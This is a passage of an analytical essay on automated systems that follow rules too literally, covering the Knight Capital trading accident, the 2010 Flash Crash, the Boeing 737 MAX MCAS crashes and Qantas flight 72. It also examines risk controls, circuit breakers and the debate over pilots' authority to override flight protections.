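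Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the brokerage TD Ameritrade, objected that automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones because they are as likely to malfunction as any other software. A false alarm would certainly have been expensive at Knight, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* records that the panellists also wanted time for explanations before a switch was triggered. But Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and its staff spent many minutes looking for an explanation. Steinberg's objection applies more to an elaborate switch than a crude one, and Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, asked the panel whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. Knight already had automatic shutdowns, but they covered only certain strategies of one trading group.

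### Controls that need no understanding

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was meant to prevent this kind of accident and was already in force. Adopted in November 2010, it requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed a preset limit on the firm's capital or a customer's credit, or that appear to be mistakes. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC explained its concern with the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

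The controls must therefore be automatic and act before an order leaves the firm. They must also count orders sent, because a firm that waits for reports of completed trades may already have sent far more orders than it can afford. SEC staff later clarified in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a floor broker who takes an order by telephone and trades it by hand may check it by hand, but any use of an electronic system requires automated controls.

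Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and judged that they complied. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router, but the 212 orders had nothing wrong with them at that stage. Another control kept prices within 9.5% of the best quoted market price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the opening, and it would not have limited the number of trades.

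Knight had some warning from a smaller accident in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and its automated quotes on Monday morning cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Wiener's point about failsafe devices applies here, since the new precautions protected only against a danger Knight had already met.

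In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The main controls that it found missing were these:

| Missing control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Second review of an installation | Whether all eight servers have the same software |
| Retest after moving the counter | Whether Power Peg stops when an order is complete |
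| Monitoring of the e-mails | Whether the router is producing unexpected errors |
| Comparison at the router's exit | Whether orders going out match orders that came in |
| Capital limit for the whole firm | Whether the money at risk exceeds a fixed sum |
| Procedure for incidents | Whether to disconnect a faulty system |

None of these requires knowing why a customer wanted the shares. The comparison at the router's exit comes closest to fixing the fault directly, because it replaces the missing stop condition. For each parent order, it would add the shares already traded to those in child orders still awaiting a trade, and block any new child order that would take the total above Q. This needs only addition, and the margin for error would have been very large. Even if the 212 customers had ordered 10,000 shares each, a large order for a small investor, Knight would still have traded 187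 times as many shares as they ordered.

A capital limit is blunter, but it also protects against unforeseen faults, as a price ceiling would have protected the booksellers. How well it works depends on what it measures. If Nanex was right about Exelon, the purchases and sales largely cancelled out, so they might not have triggered a limit on the shares held even as losses mounted. The comparison at the exit would have caught both the purchases and the sales.

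The market access rule comes close to requiring interpretation in one place. Brokers must try to block duplicate orders, and several told the SEC that this was difficult because a customer may send two identical orders on purpose. The SEC replied that they should consider the type of customer and the customer's past trading, which amounts to estimating what the customer meant. The problem was much easier inside Knight's router, because the parent order stated exactly how many shares to trade.

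Comparing output with input can show that a system has done more than its command specified, but not that the command itself was a mistake. If a customer types 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, the router will trade 10,000 and the totals will match.

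## The Flash Crash of 2010: a sell order tied to trading volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a program received a command to sell 75,000 futures contracts. It sold 75,000 and stopped, so comparing its output with its input, a check Knight Capital lacked, would have revealed no error. But the sale took only about 20 minutes. In that time the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, completed a fall of nearly 1,000 points and began to recover. The episode became known as the Flash Crash.

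The contracts were E-Minis, which trade electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and are each worth $50 times the S&P 500 index. Investors can sell E-Minis to protect themselves against a falling market while keeping their shares. The seller wanted about $4.1 billion of this protection. Fortune's *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (2010) cites a Reuters report that identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. Gary Gensler, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), told Congress that the seller did not appear to be trying to push prices down.

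The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash with the SEC. According to their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the program was instructed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

### Volume as a stand-in for buyers

A large seller wants to avoid flooding the market, and volume is a convenient guide to how much the market can absorb. If 10,000 contracts a minute are changing hands, another 900 should make little difference to the price. If trading slows to 1,000 a minute, the program slows to 90, so the seller doesn't have to predict how busy the market will be.

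But volume counts trades, while the seller needs buyers who will keep the contracts. Volume and the number of such buyers normally rise and fall together, because intermediaries who buy from a seller soon find a longer-term buyer. When longer-term buyers are scarce, intermediaries may sell to one another, and each resale adds to the volume without adding a longer-term buyer. The trade magazine aiCIO pointed out that the program also could not distinguish volume caused by eager buyers, which would have made selling easier, from volume caused by other people trying to sell.

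The speed of the sale also depended on trading volume. Over the previous three days, E-Mini volume had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that pace, a program selling 9% of volume would sell about 530 contracts a minute and take two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000. To finish in 20 minutes, it needed volume of about 42,000 contracts a minute, seven times the average.

The same seller had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several programs that accounted for price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

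### From 2:32 to 2:51

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, according to the official report's summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). By 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%, and the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

The program started at 2:32. Its first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44, competing with the program for the remaining buyers. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Volume rose as traders passed contracts to one another, so the program sold faster.

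In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. Those orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, enough to absorb about 25 seconds of the program's selling at its average rate up to then. Volume was therefore high when few buy orders were left, which made it a poor guide to how fast the program could safely sell.

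At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied after the pause and soon began to rise. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51 as prices recovered.

### How strong was the loop?

A small model illustrates the feedback loop in the official account. Suppose the program sells S contracts in a minute, other people trade B contracts for their own reasons, and intermediaries resell each of the program's contracts k times within the minute. Total volume is then B + (1 + k)·S, and the program's sales in the next minute are

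0.09·(B + (1 + k)·S)

Each extra contract sold now adds 0.09(1 + k) contracts to the next minute's sales. This number, the loop gain, exceeds 1 when k is above about 10. The table assumes that B stays at 10,000 and that the program sells 900 contracts in the first minute.

| Resales per contract (k) | Loop gain | Sales in the tenth minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 | 76 minutes |
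| 5 | 0.54 | 1,952 | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 5,862 | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 1.17 | 20,154 | 10 minutes |

A feedback loop can do a lot of damage even if its gain stays below 1. With nine resales per contract, the program's sales level off at 9,000 a minute, ten times their initial rate.

The real value of k is hard to establish. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used confidential records of every E-Mini trade and found that volume over the 36 minutes of fall and recovery increased by about 14 times the size of the sell order. If the program's contracts had caused all of the increase, each would have changed hands 14 times, giving a loop gain of 1.26.

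But other traders were selling too. Accounts that ended the day as substantial net sellers sold about 239,000 contracts in those 36 minutes, and the program's 75,000 were less than a third of that. If intermediaries resold everyone's contracts equally often, each contract changed hands about 4.4 times and the loop gain was only 0.4. At that gain, feedback from its own sales would have made the program sell about two-thirds faster. This estimate seems more realistic than 1.26, because nothing suggests that intermediaries treated the program's contracts differently from anyone else's.

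An average over 36 minutes could hide a short burst with a gain above 1. The hot-potato trading just before the pause, the obvious candidate for such a burst, came too late to drive the fall. At 9% of volume, the program would have sold at most about 2,400 more contracts in response to those 27,000. It would have spread these sales over the following minute, most of which came after the pause.

### Did the program sell as described?

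The official account drew objections almost at once. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, called it "pure speculation" that rising volume had made the program sell faster, and asked for a simulation to demonstrate the effect. He also doubted that high-frequency traders' first 3,300 contracts, worth about $180 million, were enough to cause a crisis.

Nanex, the market data company that later analysed Knight's trades, obtained the program's trading data from Waddell & Reed. According to aiCIO, Nanex claimed that most of the selling came after the low, during the rebound, and that the program stopped completely when prices fell sharply. The first claim agrees with the official figures of about 35,000 contracts sold before the pause and 40,000 after it. The second contradicts the description of a program that ignored price. If Nanex was right, these stops broke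 the feedback loop when it could have done the most harm.

Waddell & Reed had an interest in this conclusion because its share price had fallen more than 20% since the crash, although its broker, Barclays, certified the data. Flood's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* reported that the program belonged to Barclays, and that people close to the trade said it had handled much larger orders without trouble. But the regulators had found only two E-Mini sell orders of this size or larger in a single day over the previous year. Most of the larger orders must therefore have been more than a year old, in other markets, spread over more than a day, or orders to buy. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed both the seller and the broker and was confident of its description. It would not say whether investigators had spoken to the engineers responsible for the program.

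Kirilenko and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of 500,000 contracts traded between 2:32 and the pause, if high-frequency traders and market makers had their usual share of the day's trading. The program sold 35,000, about 7% of that total and below its 9% target. Stopping during sharp price falls would explain the shortfall, but so would the rule's one-minute lag, because a program that sells 9% of the last minute's volume falls behind whenever volume is rising. The totals therefore do not show which description is right.

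### Other reasons for the fall

Many investors blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the 16 most active high-frequency trading accounts and found that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell. Together, those accounts rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts, too few to have caused or prevented the fall unless they had traded very differently.

High-frequency traders made the crash worse. When only a few buy orders remain at the best price, they tend to sell to those buyers first and then offer to buy at the next price down. On the three days before the crash, they made 34% of the sales that traded immediately against waiting buy orders, but sold 55% of the last 100 contracts before each drop in price. In a calm market this only moves the price a few milliseconds sooner, but in a falling one, slower intermediaries get stuck with losses and withdraw,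 which leaves fewer buy orders and lets the price fall faster. This second feedback loop runs through price, and the 9% rule contributes to it only as one source of sales.

The regulators drew on an early version of the study, so it is not an independent check on the official account. Its data are also confidential, and Kirilenko and colleagues thought it unlikely that other researchers could ever confirm the results.

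Normally, when E-Minis become cheap, traders buy them and sell equivalent shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This passes some of the selling pressure to the stock market. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, found suggestive evidence that these trades broke down, leaving the seller dependent on buyers in the futures market alone. They put the breakdown at roughly 2:44:27, about a minute before the low, so it could help explain the final plunge but not the earlier decline.

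*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) comes closest to the demonstration Varma wanted. It simulates a market with two high-frequency traders and a third agent that represents everyone else. It finds that the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who take up existing orders to slower, longer-term traders. It concludes that a large, badly executed sale in an unsettled market was enough to explain the crash, but acknowledges that other explanations could also fit. This broadly supports the official account, but a result about the mix of traders does not show that the volume loop was necessary.

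The sale may have been large enough to cause much of the price drop without a feedback loop, even though it was only about 3% of a normal day's E-Mini volume. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) compared five crashes and argued that very large orders can move prices substantially even in highly liquid markets, and that selling fast probably magnifies the temporary part of the effect. On this view, the volume rule mattered mainly because it made the sale so fast.

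In April 2015 the Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in suburban London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, notes the allegation that his false orders made up about 29% of all E-Mini sell orders that day. Sarao later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

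Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. He typically placed sell orders for about 2,400 contracts, far enough above the market price that they would not trade. In data from 34 days, orders of this size and position lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The market fell about 500 basis points before the pause. Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some program was monitoring such orders and reacted badly to them.

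The number of waiting buy orders fell by more than 99% while volume soared, so a program tied to that number instead of volume would have slowed almost to a halt before the pause. But waiting orders are easy to fake, as Sarao's were, and fake buy orders could have led such a program to sell too fast.

The best-supported part of the official explanation is that volume failed as a proxy for available buyers. Volume multiplied while buyers disappeared, and a sale that would have taken over two hours at the previous days' pace took 20 minutes. The evidence for a runaway volume loop is much weaker. If its gain was near 0.4, most of the acceleration came from trading that the program's own contracts did not generate directly. The program's sales may still have frightened other people into selling. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, told aiCIO that the sale was "the domino that started the decline".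 If so, the program was part of a longer loop through prices and other traders' reactions, and nobody has measured that loop's gain.

### One pause for everyone, or many separate ones

According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange stopped trading for five seconds if the next trade would fall outside a range of 6 index points. This happened at 2:45:28, when the next trade would have lowered the price by 6.5 points. During the pause traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. Buyers could therefore return without racing the high-frequency traders, and the feedback loop through price had no new prices to act on.

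The pause seems to have interrupted the loop that was driving the price down, but the volume rule kept pushing the program's sales up. The program sold an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause and more than 7,000 a minute afterwards, yet the price rose because longer-term buyers had come back. During the fall, these buyers had bought about 50,000 contracts net, while longer-term sellers sold about 84,000. During the recovery, each side traded about 110,000.

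Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. The normal relationship between E-Mini prices in Chicago and SPY orders on the Nasdaq exchange did not return until about 2:55. They also found that reports of some SPY trades had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the reports as late, and the recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned once they could identify the old prices. Aldrich and colleagues called this explanation preliminary, and the pause may have allowed the feed to catch up.

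Pauses had the opposite effect in the market for individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after an unusually large price change so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. This was sensible for each firm, but when many of them stopped at about 2:45, they withdrew their buy orders while other people's sell orders kept arriving.

Some of those orders came from small investors who had told their brokers in advance to sell if a share fell to a certain price. Such an order protects against a loss as long as somebody is offering a reasonable price. That afternoon, the only offers to buy some shares were placeholder quotes, which market makers post far from the real price because they are required to quote at all times. Orders to sell at the market price were executed literally, so those shares sold for whatever the placeholder offered. Accenture,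 a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

The existing market-wide circuit breakers, which could have halted trading in all shares, did not trigger that day. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, initially those of companies in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every American exchange would pause trading in it for five minutes, so that buyers and sellers would stop and resume at the same time.

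## Airliners that act on false readings: the 737 MAX and Airbus flight protections

The program behind the Flash Crash had accurate figures for trading volume, though volume was a poor guide to the number of buyers. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a short-haul airliner, a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) acted on false readings. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor on the aircraft's nose gave badly wrong readings, and MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS did this without any command from the pilots, by literally following a rule that Boeing's engineers had written in advance.

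### Why Boeing added MCAS

An angle-of-attack sensor measures the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The 737 has one sensor on each side of its nose.

A pilot raises or lowers the nose with the control column, which moves the elevators, two hinged panels at the back of the tail. The horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface in front of them, also pivots. Pilots adjust it with switches on the control wheel until the aircraft stays level with no force on the column, which they call trimming. A scale in the cockpit shows the stabiliser's position from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 units, each equal to one degree. The two aircraft took off at 6.6 and 5.6 units. If the stabiliser moves towards 0, the pilot must pull on the column to stay level, and beyond some point the elevators cannot keep the nose up.

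The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains why Boeing wanted MCAS, a program that moves the stabiliser. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their casings changed how it handled at steep angles of attack. The column could become lighter to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, which certification rules forbid. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel enough like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at steep angles of attack, so the pilot had to pull harder.

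MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps (the wing panels extended for take-off and landing) were fully retracted. On each flight, it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to move it nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was active. Pilots naturally pull back when the nose drops, but doing so no longer stopped the stabiliser if MCAS was moving it.

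### How the limit grew

In the original design, one MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where flight tests had shown that the stabiliser needed to move further, and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. The limit at high speed stayed close to 0.6 degrees.

Boeing had rated a false activation as "major", less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and kept that rating after the change. Under that rating, MCAS could rely on a single sensor, and Boeing did not have to trace every combination of faults that could trigger it. According to KNKT, Boeing's simulator tests never let a false activation run to the full 2.5 degrees. They also moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms a faulty sensor causes.

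Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activations. They judged these no worse than a single one because they assumed the pilot would trim the aircraft fully back to normal each time. The design's safety depended heavily on that assumption.

### Lion Air 610

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Engineers had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. They should have caught the error in the test that follows installation, but KNKT could not establish that they had done the test successfully.

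As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's column began to shake, the standard warning of a stall, and it shook for most of the flight. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct both. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The crew then extended the flaps again at the captain's request, which disabled MCAS for more than two and a half minutes. Neither pilot could have known this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals and the training.

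After the flaps retracted a second time, the following cycle began:

1. The sensor reading was above MCAS's threshold, so MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second.
2. The pilot pressed the trim switch, which stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back.
3. The pilot released the switch, and MCAS waited five seconds.
4. The reading was still above the threshold, so MCAS activated again, with a fresh allowance of up to 2.5 degrees.

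MCAS was supposed to stop and return the stabiliser to its starting position once the angle of attack fell below a threshold. But the sensor was reading 21 degrees too high, so the reading could not fall below that threshold in ordinary level flight.

The pilot's own correction restarted the cycle. KNKT points out that if a pilot had not used the trim switch at all, MCAS would not have reset and could not have activated again. The pilot's corrections took effect promptly, unlike those in the Gripen's pilot-induced oscillation, which made things worse because they took effect too late.

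The chronology in KNKT's report lists 27 MCAS activations during the flight, 26 of them in the last six and a half minutes. The captain countered 21 of those 26, usually bringing the stabiliser back above 5 units. He then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer had been looking for and reading a checklist on unreliable airspeed, and his trim inputs to counter MCAS were much shorter.

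| Time (UTC) | MCAS moves nose-down for | Stabiliser then at | First officer trims nose-up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 5 seconds in all |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ends | not recorded | none |

By the end, the first officer was pulling with up to 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull. The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

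### Why a limit on each activation did not limit the total

Suppose that MCAS moves the stabiliser down by m degrees in each cycle and the pilot moves it back by c. If it starts at position s₀, then after n cycles it is at

s₀ − n·(m − c)

MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, with no limit on the number of activations. If a pilot reverses only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, the stabiliser loses half a degree per cycle and goes from 5.5 units to 0 after 11 cycles. Boeing's judgement that repetition was harmless is correct only if the pilot fully reverses each movement, so that no loss accumulates.

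According to the recorded times, MCAS ran for about 96 seconds in total over its 21 activations while the captain was flying. At 0.27 degrees per second, that is roughly 26 degrees of nose-down movement, more than the stabiliser's whole range, but the captain trimmed nearly all of it back. In the first four activations while the first officer was flying, MCAS ran for 23 seconds and moved the stabiliser about 6 degrees. He trimmed back only about 1 degree, so the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 in under 50 seconds.

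The losses added up, as Knight Capital's orders did, but did not grow from one cycle to the next. Raising the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made each loss more than four times larger. KNKT calculated that two uncorrected activations at the higher limit could move the stabiliser to its nose-down stop. At the original limit, it would have taken seven activations to reach the stop from the neutral position, 4.2 degrees away. The higher limit left pilots far less time, but even the original design did not limit the total movement.

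A limit measured from the stabiliser's position before the first activation would have fixed this. If MCAS could never move the stabiliser more than 2.5 degrees below that position, it would have stopped at 2.9 units instead of 0.3 with the first officer flying. The Ethiopian accident suggests that he might still have been unable to hold the aircraft at that setting.

### What the pilots could have done

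The 737 has two switches beside the thrust levers that cut electric power to the stabiliser, which pilots can then adjust by hand with a wheel. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the crew faced the same false reading. They used the switches after 12 activations and landed safely, though it took them three minutes and 40 seconds to find this remedy. Their written report did not mention the shaking control column or their use of the switches, so the next crew set off without that information.

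Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a checklist. KNKT disagreed because a typical runaway is continuous, while MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and stayed off for five seconds. The trim wheel turns noisily whenever the stabiliser moves, but the shaking control column may have drowned out the sound, and another 737 system also moves the stabiliser in normal flight.

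A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped. Boeing had meant every MAX to have this warning, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

KNKT also criticised the crew's coordination and the first officer's handling of the aircraft, a weakness already noted in his training records. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counted nine contributing factors in KNKT's findings, so KNKT did not blame MCAS alone.

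### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the first accident, regulators told airlines to inform their pilots about false nose-down commands and how to stop them. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, faced the situation those instructions covered.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) records that the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right sensor's stayed near 15. After the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain trimmed up for only two seconds, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. This time he held the trim switch for nine seconds, which cut the activation short and left the stabiliser at 2.3 units.

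The first officer suggested using the cut-out switches, and the crew most likely did so about 38 seconds after the first activation, far sooner than the Denpasar crew had. The computer issued a third nose-down command, but the stabiliser did not move.

The recorder logs MCAS's commands even when the switches are off. It shows none for the next two and a half minutes, although the sensor was still wrong. The pilots could not use electric trim during that time, so the lack of commands fits KNKT's explanation that MCAS reset only after a pilot used electric trim.

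But the switches had frozen the stabiliser in a nose-down position. The two pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds, and the aircraft accelerated past its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. The first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain it was not working. Dekker and Woods say the air pressure on the tail at that speed made the wheel too hard to turn.

The crew then turned the power back on, apparently to use the electric trim. They pressed the switch only twice, briefly, and the stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units. About five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser to 1.0. The nose dropped more than 8 degrees in three and a half seconds, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute after the activation, killing all 157 people on board.

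### The investigators disagree

AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' conclusion that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which they called "unrecoverable". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part because Boeing is American, did not accept this as the full explanation. It told the Ethiopians that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The French agency BEA, which read the flight recorders, took a similar view. Its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists a damaged sensor, inappropriate actions by the crew and the activation of MCAS.

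When the Ethiopian report appeared without its comments, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

Much of the disagreement arises because each side is considering a different part of the flight. The Denpasar crew's safe landing shows that pilots could survive this kind of fault, which supports the NTSB's position. Recovery was much harder once the Ethiopian aircraft was flying fast with its stabiliser at 2.3 units, and the crew had very little time after the fourth activation.

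Speed is central to the criticism of the crew. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines remained at take-off power. The pilots mentioned the speed several times but did not reduce power by hand, which they could have done. The false reading also contributed. It made the left and right airspeed readings disagree, so the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power, stopped receiving valid commands. The crew received no explicit alert about this.

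The investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau pointed to electrical and flight-control faults in the preceding months, and reported that airport witnesses had found no remains of a bird. The cause matters for assigning responsibility, but MCAS would have responded to the false reading the same way in either case.

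A third dispute is over what the pilots had learnt. The NTSB called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Aviation Week adds that these were written instructions and that regulators had not required formal training. The crew's quick use of the switches suggests that the information had reached them, but it had not prepared them for a stabiliser they could not move by hand.

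### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In a statement on KNKT's findings, Boeing said MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed and only once in response to a false reading, and that the pilot would always be able to overcome its maximum effect with the control column. Boeing also revised its manuals and pilot training.

Comparing the sensors would have prevented both accidents, because in each case one sensor was right. Two sensors are not enough to identify the faulty one, but the software can stop moving the stabiliser when they disagree. The pilots then lose only a handling aid that they rarely need.

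The other two changes protect against a false reading that gets past the comparison, such as when both sensors fail in the same way. Allowing only one activation sets n to 1 in the formula above, so the limit on each activation becomes a limit on the total. The pilot can then hold the aircraft with the column without trimming perfectly. Unlike the comparison, these limits do not depend on anyone having foreseen how the sensors might fail.

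### "Wrong, strong, and silent"

Dekker and Woods use both accidents to illustrate the danger they named in 2024, automation that is "wrong," "strong" and "silent." By "wrong" they mean literal-minded in Woods's sense, as MCAS was when it acted on a model in which the nose was dangerously high. Automation is strong when it has the authority to act on its own, and silent when its operators cannot easily see what it is doing or will do next. Dekker and Woods add that operators often struggle to change what such a system is doing without switching it off.

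The Ethiopian accident is their best evidence for the last point. The crew could either keep both electric trim and MCAS on or turn both off. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have let them use electric trim to correct the stabiliser.

The word "silent" needs some qualification, since the trim wheel was turning beside the pilots' knees. But the wheel also turned for other reasons, and nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. They also describe the cycle more simply than KNKT does, writing that MCAS would reactivate as long as the false reading lasted but not mentioning that the pilot's trimming reset it.

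Dekker and Woods also reject the defence that MCAS performed as designed. They argue that this defence draws the boundary of the system too narrowly. A system that acts on a sensor includes the sensor, the alerts and the controls that let people intervene.

They argue that designers should treat this kind of misbehaviour as a main risk in its own right, because similar accidents keep happening for different technical reasons. This is their answer to the objection that MCAS was simply a bad design, and that ordinary engineering practice would have given it a second sensor. An accident ten years earlier supports their argument, because it happened to an aircraft that compared angle-of-attack data from three sources.

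### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three flight-data units began to produce brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data and pitched the aircraft down.

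The computers had a filter against such errors. When a reading differed sharply from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This was generally very effective, but it could fail when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. If the second spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers accepted a false value, even though the other two units were working correctly.

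The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A milder command followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The crew landed the aircraft and nobody died.

Airbus redesigned the filter. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had caused a pitch-down. According to Australian Aviation, the ATSB never found out what had triggered the spikes, so the redesign had to make the computers tolerate the bad data.

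### Should the pilot be able to push through?

The computers on Qantas 72 were applying flight-envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within set limits of speed, angle and load. On modern Airbus airliners, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which in normal operation keep the aircraft within those limits however hard the pilot pulls. Pulling fully back produces the highest angle of attack the software allows, which is short of a stall. The French engineers who commented on the Gripen wanted similar protection for fighters.

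Boeing has traditionally given the pilot final authority over the aircraft. On the 777, for example, the computers make the controls heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

The argument for Airbus's approach is that a frightened pilot trying to avoid a mountain has little time for precision, and can pull fully back and get close to the wing's maximum lift without having to judge how near a stall is. This helped in January 2009, when an Airbus A320 lost power in both engines after hitting geese over New York and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River. Just before touchdown, the aircraft was flying slowly and he pulled the sidestick fully back. American investigators found that the protection let him do this without risking a stall. The software also slightly softened his last nose-up command. All 155 people on board survived,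 though the protection was only one of several reasons.

The argument for Boeing's approach is that the pilot may have information the software lacks. A sensor may be wrong, or the pilot may have good reason to exceed a limit, such as bending the wings to avoid hitting the ground. A hard limit prevents the pilot from doing this even when it is necessary.

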